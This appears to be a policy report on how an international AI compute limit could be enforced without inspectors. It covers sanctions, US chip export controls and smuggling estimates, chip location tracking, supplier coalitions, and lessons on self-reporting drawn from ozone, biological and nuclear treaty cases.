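Banks are probably the best targets for pressure. Most large banks need access to the dollar, and they have seen others penalized for taking risks. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite evidence that targets are more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions. Iacoviello reports that cutting off finance before trade works better than trade sanctions alone.

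The same method works on third countries. Felbermayr and colleagues report that American pressure on other countries did Cuba considerably more damage than the direct loss of trade with the United States. Such pressure is a way to deal with a black knight's companies, if not its government. But the United States has this power much more than the UN does, and its use depends on Washington caring about the violation. Each use also gives other countries a reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar, as China has been doing.

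The loss of foreign customers would hurt a company that sells AI services abroad, though not a military laboratory. Travel bans and asset freezes can reach the people involved in either. The Council used measures against individuals in 73 percent of the consortium's episodes. There is little evidence that travel bans change generals' minds. AI researchers may be more sensitive to them, because many of the best could work in another country, and a listing would close off foreign jobs, conferences and co-authors. Some might refuse to join a forbidden project for that reason. The effect would be weaker in a country that already stops its researchers from leaving.

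Unlike the other losses sanctions impose, the loss of imported parts can delay a project even if no one changes their mind. In 2014 the United States barred its energy companies from supplying Russia with the technology to reach difficult Arctic, offshore and shale oil. The aim was to hold back production over years, which did not require Russia to agree to anything.

### Changing a decision or delaying a project

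Pape distinguishes economic sanctions, which are meant to change a government's behaviour by hurting its economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to delay its military improvements. The distinction is useful for a compute limit because the evidence for the two is so uneven.

Threats of sanctions have a better record of changing a government's choice than sanctions themselves, but they have worked mostly against states that depended on whoever made the threat. Economic pain has rarely been enough to stop a determined government once it has started. Wallensteen and Bekaj (2025), in *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, complain that governments often impose sanctions without asking why a state wants nuclear weapons. The motive matters because a government that believes its survival is at stake will put up with a lot of economic pain.

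Iacoviello cites an estimate that comprehensive sanctions lower a country's output by about 2 percentage points a year, with the losses building up. A $1 trillion economy that would otherwise stay the same size would lose a total of about $300 billion over five years. With a 6 percent chance of punishment, as in the earlier example, that loss would deter a violation worth up to $18 billion. But complete trade bans have become extremely rare, covering less than 0.1 percent of country pairs since 2003, so a realistic penalty would be much smaller.

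Delay is a more modest aim, and sanctions can achieve it without the target's consent. How long it lasts depends on how fast the technology moves. If sanctions halve the number of chips a laboratory can use, while better algorithms cut the compute it needs by a factor of three each year, the laboratory makes up the loss in less than eight months. If sanctions took away 90 percent of its chips, it would need about two years and a month. The laboratory would still be behind rivals with the same algorithms and more chips, but a treaty that bans a capability is meant to keep everyone from reaching it at all. The sanctions would also have to be in place before the laboratory obtained the chips.

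## Could the countries that supply AI chips enforce the limits instead?

A laboratory needs chips to break a compute limit, and companies in a few countries make nearly all the advanced ones. Those countries' governments can refuse to license a sale on suspicion alone, without a Security Council vote that a permanent member could veto. The United States has withheld AI chips from China since 2022. Its aim was to protect its own security, not to enforce a treaty, but the results give some idea of what a supplier can achieve.

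### A supply chain with very few suppliers

Koopmanschap and Barten and MIRI describe much the same bottlenecks in making an advanced AI chip.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning the chip's circuits | Mostly American companies, above all Nvidia |
| Lithography machines | Building the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Only ASML (Netherlands) |
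| Fabrication | Making the processors | Almost entirely TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | Joining the processor and memory | Mainly TSMC |

A country shut out of this chain would have to reproduce every step. China is trying, and MIRI calls its progress slow. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today.

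The United States also controls many sales of chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can need an American licence. The version of the rule for advanced AI chips applies worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, so it covers Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

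Withholding chips is what Pape calls a strategic embargo, so it can delay a project even if the government behind it never gives in. Suppliers can also refuse to sell chips before a training run starts, but they can't undo an earlier sale. MIRI expects old chips to wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years, much longer than a training run.

### American controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, runs the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers the first two rounds, after which the controls changed direction several times.

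| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | The rules extend to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits |
| December 2024 | The rules extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, another slowed-down chip, needs a licence; Washington relents in July |
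| January 2026 | BIS starts to judge sales of the faster H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence to equip foreign data centers that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies |

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for American goods and usually won't get one. Companies can easily get around it through subsidiaries. The United States restricted Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023, and two years later added six of its subsidiaries, some of which had helped Inspur evade the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

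In September 2025 BIS extended the list automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year, as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. China used its own leverage as a supplier to get the American rule suspended.

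The H200 matches the H100's peak arithmetic speed and has more memory. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips, and BIS approved 879,868. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military.

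China then held up the deliveries itself, which weakens a supplier's threat to withhold chips. The first H200s arrived in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter ending in late October, but then stopped shipping them and didn't explain why.

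### Closing the rental loophole

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could often avoid the controls by renting restricted chips in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply any data center that gives a company headquartered in China, or in one of 22 other places, access to computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed in the earlier examples, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. A Chinese company could therefore comply with the American rule and still break the limit in the draft treaties.

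Under the rule, if a data center will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that its supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A referral without inspectors gives the benefit of the doubt instead.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports. It may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Even chips already installed can need a new authorisation if the data center starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS would struggle to learn of the change unless the operator reported it.

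### What Huawei and Zhipu built

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, on the Entity List in 2019. The next year it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and kept developing its Ascend AI chips.

According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of the H100's performance, and TSMC probably made it illicitly. If so, Huawei's best available chip was partly the result of a failure of the controls, not a Chinese replacement for foreign manufacturing. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, with performance close to the H200's, at the end of 2027. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024.

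Huawei also makes far fewer chips than its American competitors sell. An average of several estimates by CNAS, quoted in the same analysis, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about five times the computing power Huawei was expected to add in the whole year. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has probably held Huawei back more than a shortage of processors.

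The United States added Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, to its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu could no longer legally buy advanced American chips. A year later it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

In February 2026 Zhipu released a much larger language model, GLM-5. It reported that the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhipu said the model could run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Some press reports said Zhipu had also trained it on Huawei chips. Training on them is harder than running the model on them, and the claim is very hard for outsiders to check, since Zhipu could have used Nvidia chips bought before the listing. Whichever chips it used, Zhipu released a model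 trained with nearly seven times the proposed compute limit about thirteen months after the United States listed the company.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total compute. It does not include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

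The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which the researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling went undetected. The researchers assumed outsiders had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

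Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs errors could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company for resale in China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. In a smaller case, the American firm Hao Global made a plea deal over a scheme that apparently got 1,776 H100s into China. That was a tiny share of the trade, but the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a week.

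Large companies have also paid penalties for breaking the rules. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments of chipmaking equipment to SMIC. Such penalties give big manufacturers a good reason to check their customers, but they do little to deter a front company that can shut down quickly.

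### Can suppliers track a chip after they sell it?

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up.

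The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department could choose location signals, audits at the buyer's site or other methods, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound for audits, but location signals could be sent much more often.

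Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's tracking software.

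Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Of those two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. None of the three bills was law yet.

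Tracking would make it harder to build a hidden cluster from new chips. It would not cover the many chips already sold without tracking, or show what any chip was computing.

### Did the controls hold China back or push it to replace American chips?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, at the end of 2025, or some 9 percent of the world total. Huawei's output was too small to close the gap.

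Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. James reports that domestic chips had taken over much of China's market by the time the first H200s arrived. Chinese AI developers have also stayed competitive, with their best models only months behind the strongest American ones in late 2026. The Record reported in November that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap and worked well.

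Smugglers' prices are good evidence that the shortage was real. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few companies would pay that if Huawei could sell them enough chips that were just as good. Beijing would also have less need to delay H200 imports if Chinese companies already preferred domestic chips.

It is harder to show that the controls caused the substitution. China had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But a Chinese company that might suddenly lose its American supplier has a reason to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips perform somewhat worse. The controls probably caused a shortage for several years and gave China more reason to end it, though so far the evidence for the shortage is better.

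Good Chinese models are weak evidence for either view, because their developers could have trained them on smuggled or rented American chips. A US congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Export controls can slow China's largest projects, but they can't keep China below the limits in the drafts, because those limits are low enough to exceed even with a chip shortage. If all the chips Huawei is estimated to make in 2026 worked together, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 45 minutes. Export controls would work much better against a country with no chip industry and few chips.

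### Chips in exchange for compliance

The American controls are not a test of whether suppliers can deter violations. China would not get more chips by obeying a compute limit, because the United States restricts sales to it for other reasons. To deter violations, suppliers would have to keep selling to countries that comply and stop selling to those that don't.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual projects. A country would qualify if its regulators met agreed standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries.

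A country that failed to enforce these trade limits against a violator could lose its own certification and market access. Governments would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcement, whereas in the Security Council a single veto can block it. The scheme could also start with a small group of countries.

Denying certification would not require proof of a secret training run either, because a government could fail to qualify just by refusing to let outsiders assess its regulators. That is useful when no one inspects data centers, although the certifying organisation would still need its own staff and access.

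The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, which is its biggest gap. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence, so a laboratory on an army base could fall outside the standards. A chip embargo would hurt that laboratory only if the country lost its certification for some other reason.

Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. MIRI's proposed treaty would likewise offer member countries access to supervised computing clusters.

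The United States already makes smaller bargains of this kind. The Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). A sales contract can therefore provide some of the monitoring that a treaty lacks. But buyers could also use the chips they receive as a reward to break the limits. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours.

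In 1974, India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules without needing the Security Council. Its members generally require buyers to accept IAEA inspections. A similar group for AI chips would have no inspectors, so it would need conditions that suppliers could check themselves, using evidence such as chip locations and customer records.

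### The Montreal trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is the most encouraging precedent for trade limits on outsiders. Its members had to stop importing the main controlled gases from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993. A country that stayed out could not expect to take over the trade that members gave up, and it risked losing its supply. The treaty exempted non-members that could show they were following its rules. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

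The trade ban was one of several reasons. A fund paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell, so no one can separate the effect of the ban from that of the money and the new products. AI developers have no comparable substitute for large amounts of compute, so countries would have to give up more under a compute limit.

The ozone treaty also shows which trade bans customs officers can apply. They can test a gas or look for it inside a refrigerator. In 1993, the treaty's members decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with the gases but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose has the same difficulty, since a customs officer can't tell whether a company used an uncertified AI system to design a car. A ban on exporting AI chips is much easier to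 apply.

The trade ban also did not stop violations inside member countries. China had joined the treaty long before factories there caused the CFC-11 emissions.

### Who would cut off the suppliers?

Many of the companies that a compute limit would affect first are American, and US export controls don't restrict their chip purchases at home. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest capping chip production as well, which would affect every buyer. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory use their positions in the supply chain against American developers. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, so a threat from any of them to stop supplying Nvidia would be hard to believe.

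Companies in the supplier country also want to sell the chips. Last year Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, against a bill that would have given American buyers of AI chips priority over Chinese ones. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS also lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*.

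The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows that a supplier country can be slow to act even when no other country can veto its decision. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

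These were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Washington had also held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. A government planning a forbidden project could reasonably conclude that when a company is listed depends on politics as well as evidence.

A group of suppliers also lacks the Council's power to bind every UN member, and can only apply its own laws and put pressure on other governments. The American rules cover many foreign manufacturers because they depend on American technology, but China has no duty to follow those rules and has its own companies to protect. Under the Match Act, the United States would negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment before imposing controls on their companies if necessary. The Dutch government has a reason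 to resist because ASML expects to make about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China.

This leverage will weaken if China can make enough good chips to sell abroad. A country cut off by the American-led group could then buy from Huawei, unless China also refused to sell. MIRI's plan assumes that China would be a founding member of the coalition. Without China, the suppliers could mainly threaten countries that China is unable or unwilling to supply.

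On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

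The proposal would give Chinese officials a licensing system they could use to help enforce an international compute limit. They could also use it to favour friendly governments, including one that American suppliers had cut off.

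## Would states and developers report their own violations?

A satellite can find a data center, but the people inside know what its chips computed. If they reported a forbidden training run, nobody would have to infer it from sales records and power use. The Miotti–Wasil draft relies on states to declare their own chip clusters, and most AI laws rely on developers to report on their own models. Declaring a legal data center is fairly easy, but admitting to a breach is much harder. Without inspectors, a compute limit would partly depend on such admissions.

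### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to Becker's model of crime. A violator can report itself and pay a fixed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. If it is indifferent to risk, it confesses when:

C ≤ p × S

Suppose a company would be fined $100 million if caught in a violation, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. It will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than $30 million, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the chance is 5 percent, that maximum falls to $5 million, and if it is zero, the company will confess only if there is no penalty for doing so.

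If the penalty for confessing (C) equals the chance of being caught (p) times the penalty for those who are caught (S), violators expect the same penalty as before, so offering the lower penalty doesn't weaken deterrence. It also reduces the number of checks regulators make. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies break a rule and regulators check 30 percent of those that haven't confessed. They make 30 checks if no one confesses and 24 if all 20 violators do.

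A bigger penalty discount for confessing weakens deterrence, because a company can plan to break the rule and then confess. If a company that confesses faces no penalty and keeps what it gained, the rule deters nobody. This is a serious problem for a compute limit without inspectors, because any penalty low enough to attract confessions would also be too low to discourage violations.

In the earlier example with no inspection and a divided Security Council, a violator had a 6 percent chance of sanctions costing it $150 billion, an expected loss of $9 billion. In theory, it would confess in return for a guaranteed penalty below $9 billion, but the Council cannot easily guarantee one because its members vote on each case as it comes. Without a guarantee, confessing raises the expected loss to $30 billion, because the state supplies the proof its accusers lacked and sanctions then depend only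 on whether the Council acts, which had a 20 percent chance in that example.

The Council would probably also want the state to delete the model. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to the state, which is why it took the risk. Even if the Council promised to impose no penalty, a state that confessed would give up $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $9 billion. Somebody would have to pay it at least $1 billion to confess.

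A government that calculated correctly when it decided to cheat will therefore confess only if something has changed since. Inspectors may have arrived, a new leader may not want the project, or the model may have turned out disappointing. In the same example, inspection raises the chance of punishment to about 16 percent and the expected loss to $24 billion. A state that had cheated before the inspectors came might then confess, giving up the model and accepting a guaranteed penalty of up to $14 billion.

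### Reports that admit nothing

Governments already send each other many reports about themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information annually. The forms now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine factories, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The convention has no organisation to check the forms, only this small support unit.

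According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 106 countries filed a return in 2023, the first time the number had passed one hundred. In 2024, almost four decades after the exchange began, 113 filed, or about 60 percent of the members. Because so many countries don't file, a missing return is little reason to suspect a country.

The returns also contain too little detail to judge compliance. Members could shorten the forms so that more countries submit them, but would then learn less from each return. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 specialists, who doubted the accuracy of the returns and said that governments did little to analyse them.

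Many returns are not public either. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, five of NATO's 32 members filed nothing in 2026, and only 19 of the other 27 members' returns are public. The council is a Russian think tank with an interest in embarrassing NATO, but its complaint about missing returns would also apply to many countries outside NATO.

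The Soviet Union filed returns while it was running a huge germ weapons programme. After a senior scientist defected in 1989, the United States and Britain knew about the programme and complained privately. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which their leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 under American pressure, but did not abolish it as he had promised. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let outsiders visit its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits collapsed in 1996, and the three main sites were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

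The Soviet government would not confess even after its accusers had detected the violation. It could reasonably expect little punishment, because it had a veto in the Security Council and the United States and Britain wanted its cooperation on many other issues. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as a warning to AI negotiators about relying too heavily on self-reporting.

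CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. In August 2026, members were still negotiating over the returns and possible verification, under a consensus rule that lets any member hold up the result.

Participation is much higher under the Security Council's Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every country to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By November 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once on how they do this, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). But these reports describe laws and plans, so a government can file one without admitting a violation.

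Many of the reports are also old. The committee asked countries for updates by the end of May 2026, ahead of a review in 2027, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. In March 2026 the committee had no chair because of the wider deadlock over Council posts, and Council members were calling for it to fill vacancies in its group of experts.

A register of AI chips would probably get a similar response. Most governments would describe their laws, and many would list data centers whose locations are already public. The lists would still be useful, because an undeclared site would then be a breach in itself, but governments would leave out any site they wanted to hide.

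### Russia's warning about ozone gases

Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much of each ozone-damaging gas they produce and trade. A committee of ten member countries handles breaches. A country can refer itself to the committee if it finds it cannot comply despite its best efforts, and other members or the treaty's secretariat can also bring a case.

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the work of the protocol's non-compliance committee up to December 1995. The committee had asked 16 countries to explain why they kept failing to report data. Four did not cooperate, but about half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Mauritania responded almost immediately to a threat to cut off its treaty funding.

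The first countries to report themselves did so in 1995. Industrialised members had to stop producing and using several major gases by 1 January 1996. Russia had warned in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline, and in May 1995 it repeated the warning in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. Werksman (1996) recounts in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia wanted a delay of up to five years, financial help and no new limits on its exports.

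The committee decided to treat Russia's statement as a confession, although Russia had not called it one. This let the committee open a case, and Russia went along. In December 1995 the treaty's members recommended aid but also restricted Russia's exports of the gases, over its objections. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to sell the gases to some former Soviet republics, provided that the buyers did not resell them. Russia also had to report its progress every year, and payments would depend on its settling any questions about those reports.

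Russia broke the rules in 1996, as it had predicted. But the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reports that Russian consumption of CFCs, the main group of gases, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, weighted by the damage they do. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, approved a $60 million grant to help Russian industry stop using the gases. It had paid out about $52 million by the time the project ended in 2004, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Nearly $8 million of that went to a separate scheme to close the factories that made the gases. The scheme totalled about $26 million, and foreign governments provided most of the rest.

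Russia's CFC factories doubled their output between 1998 and 2000, their last year of production. The head of the UN Environment Programme said closing them would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia complied about five years late, with a total of about $70 million in foreign funding.

Russia's warning is the best example of self-reporting between states, but Russia risked unusually little by giving it. Other countries knew about its factories and would have noticed that they were still running. Russia had not yet broken any limit, and it had met the earlier ones mainly because its economy had collapsed. It would also have lost export markets if it had left the treaty. A government with a secret training run would be confessing to something that others might never discover, and few would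 want to reward it with money.

### South Korea in 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. In three experiments in early 2000, they had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. Other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than ten thousand times that amount. The government said the laser scientists had acted without its knowledge.

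South Korea had a strong reason to disclose the experiments that summer. In February it had brought into force the Additional Protocol, which allowed wider inspections and gave it six months to provide a fuller account of its nuclear research. Inspectors were already suspicious because they had found traces of plutonium in samples from an old research reactor in Seoul, and because, before the protocol took effect, South Korea had refused their requests to visit the laser laboratory. If it had left the experiments out of its new declaration, it would have risked being caught lying again.

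In November 2004 the IAEA's Board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern. But it did not formally find South Korea non-compliant or refer the country to the Security Council. The Board noted that the quantities of nuclear material were small, that South Korea was cooperating, and that there was no sign the experiments had continued.

Politics probably helped too. South Korea was an American ally and lobbied hard against a referral. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran at the time, and referring South Korea over a few hundred milligrams would have made it harder to explain why Iran had not been referred. North Korea complained of a double standard and cited the experiments as a reason to stay away from talks on its own weapons.

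South Korea's decision fits the theory well. New inspection rights had raised the chance of discovery, and the country lost almost nothing by giving up a few small experiments. A country that discloses a small breach and cooperates can expect similar leniency in future, which encourages honest reporting. But South Korea's disclosure would not have happened in the same way without inspectors. A treaty that only promised to negotiate inspections later would not have set the six-month deadline or led to the discovery of the plutonium traces.

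### Libya in 2003

Libya gave up much more. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let outsiders verify this. It had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan and bought documents on how to build a bomb, but it was still years away from having one.

Libya had long been under pressure. The United States had imposed broad sanctions in 1986, and the Security Council added its own in 1992, after Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Council suspended its sanctions in 1999, when Libya surrendered the suspects. It lifted them in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation, but the American sanctions remained.

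Libyan envoys approached British intelligence about the weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. Talks continued for months without a firm commitment. In early October, American and British officials had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya let American and British experts into its weapons sites later that month.

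The Bush administration credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Others pointed out that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in secret talks with American officials in 1999, years before the invasion. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock gave more credit to years of sanctions, diplomacy and believable promises of relief. That explanation fits the early offers better, but it is hard to rule out that the war hurried Muammar Gaddafi. The seizure of the ship then made denying the nuclear programme almost pointless.

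The IAEA's Board reported Libya to the Security Council in March 2004 for information only and praised its cooperation. American companies soon returned to Libya's oil fields. This looks like a success for sanctions followed by confession, but it took more than a decade and the interception of a cargo.

Libya's 2004 declaration of about 25 tonnes of mustard gas was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported a further stock that he had hidden, including artillery shells filled with the gas. Even international inspectors, who had been visiting Libya for years, had missed it, so members of a compute treaty without inspectors would have little chance of establishing whether a government had admitted to all of its forbidden models.

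Libya's experience may also discourage governments from confessing to violations. NATO aircraft helped rebels defeat Muammar Gaddafi less than eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes. North Korea said in 2011 that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened because Gaddafi was attacking his own people, but a leader deciding whether to hand over a powerful AI system might still fear being attacked afterwards.

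### What AI developers have to report

Several laws now require AI developers to report on themselves. Most reports concern large models or accidents, because no government has yet banned training above a certain size.

| Scheme | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, large models | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after reaching that size or learning that they will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
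| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incidents with the riskiest models | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State emergency office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
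| OECD reporting framework | How they manage risks | None, since it is voluntary | OECD | None |

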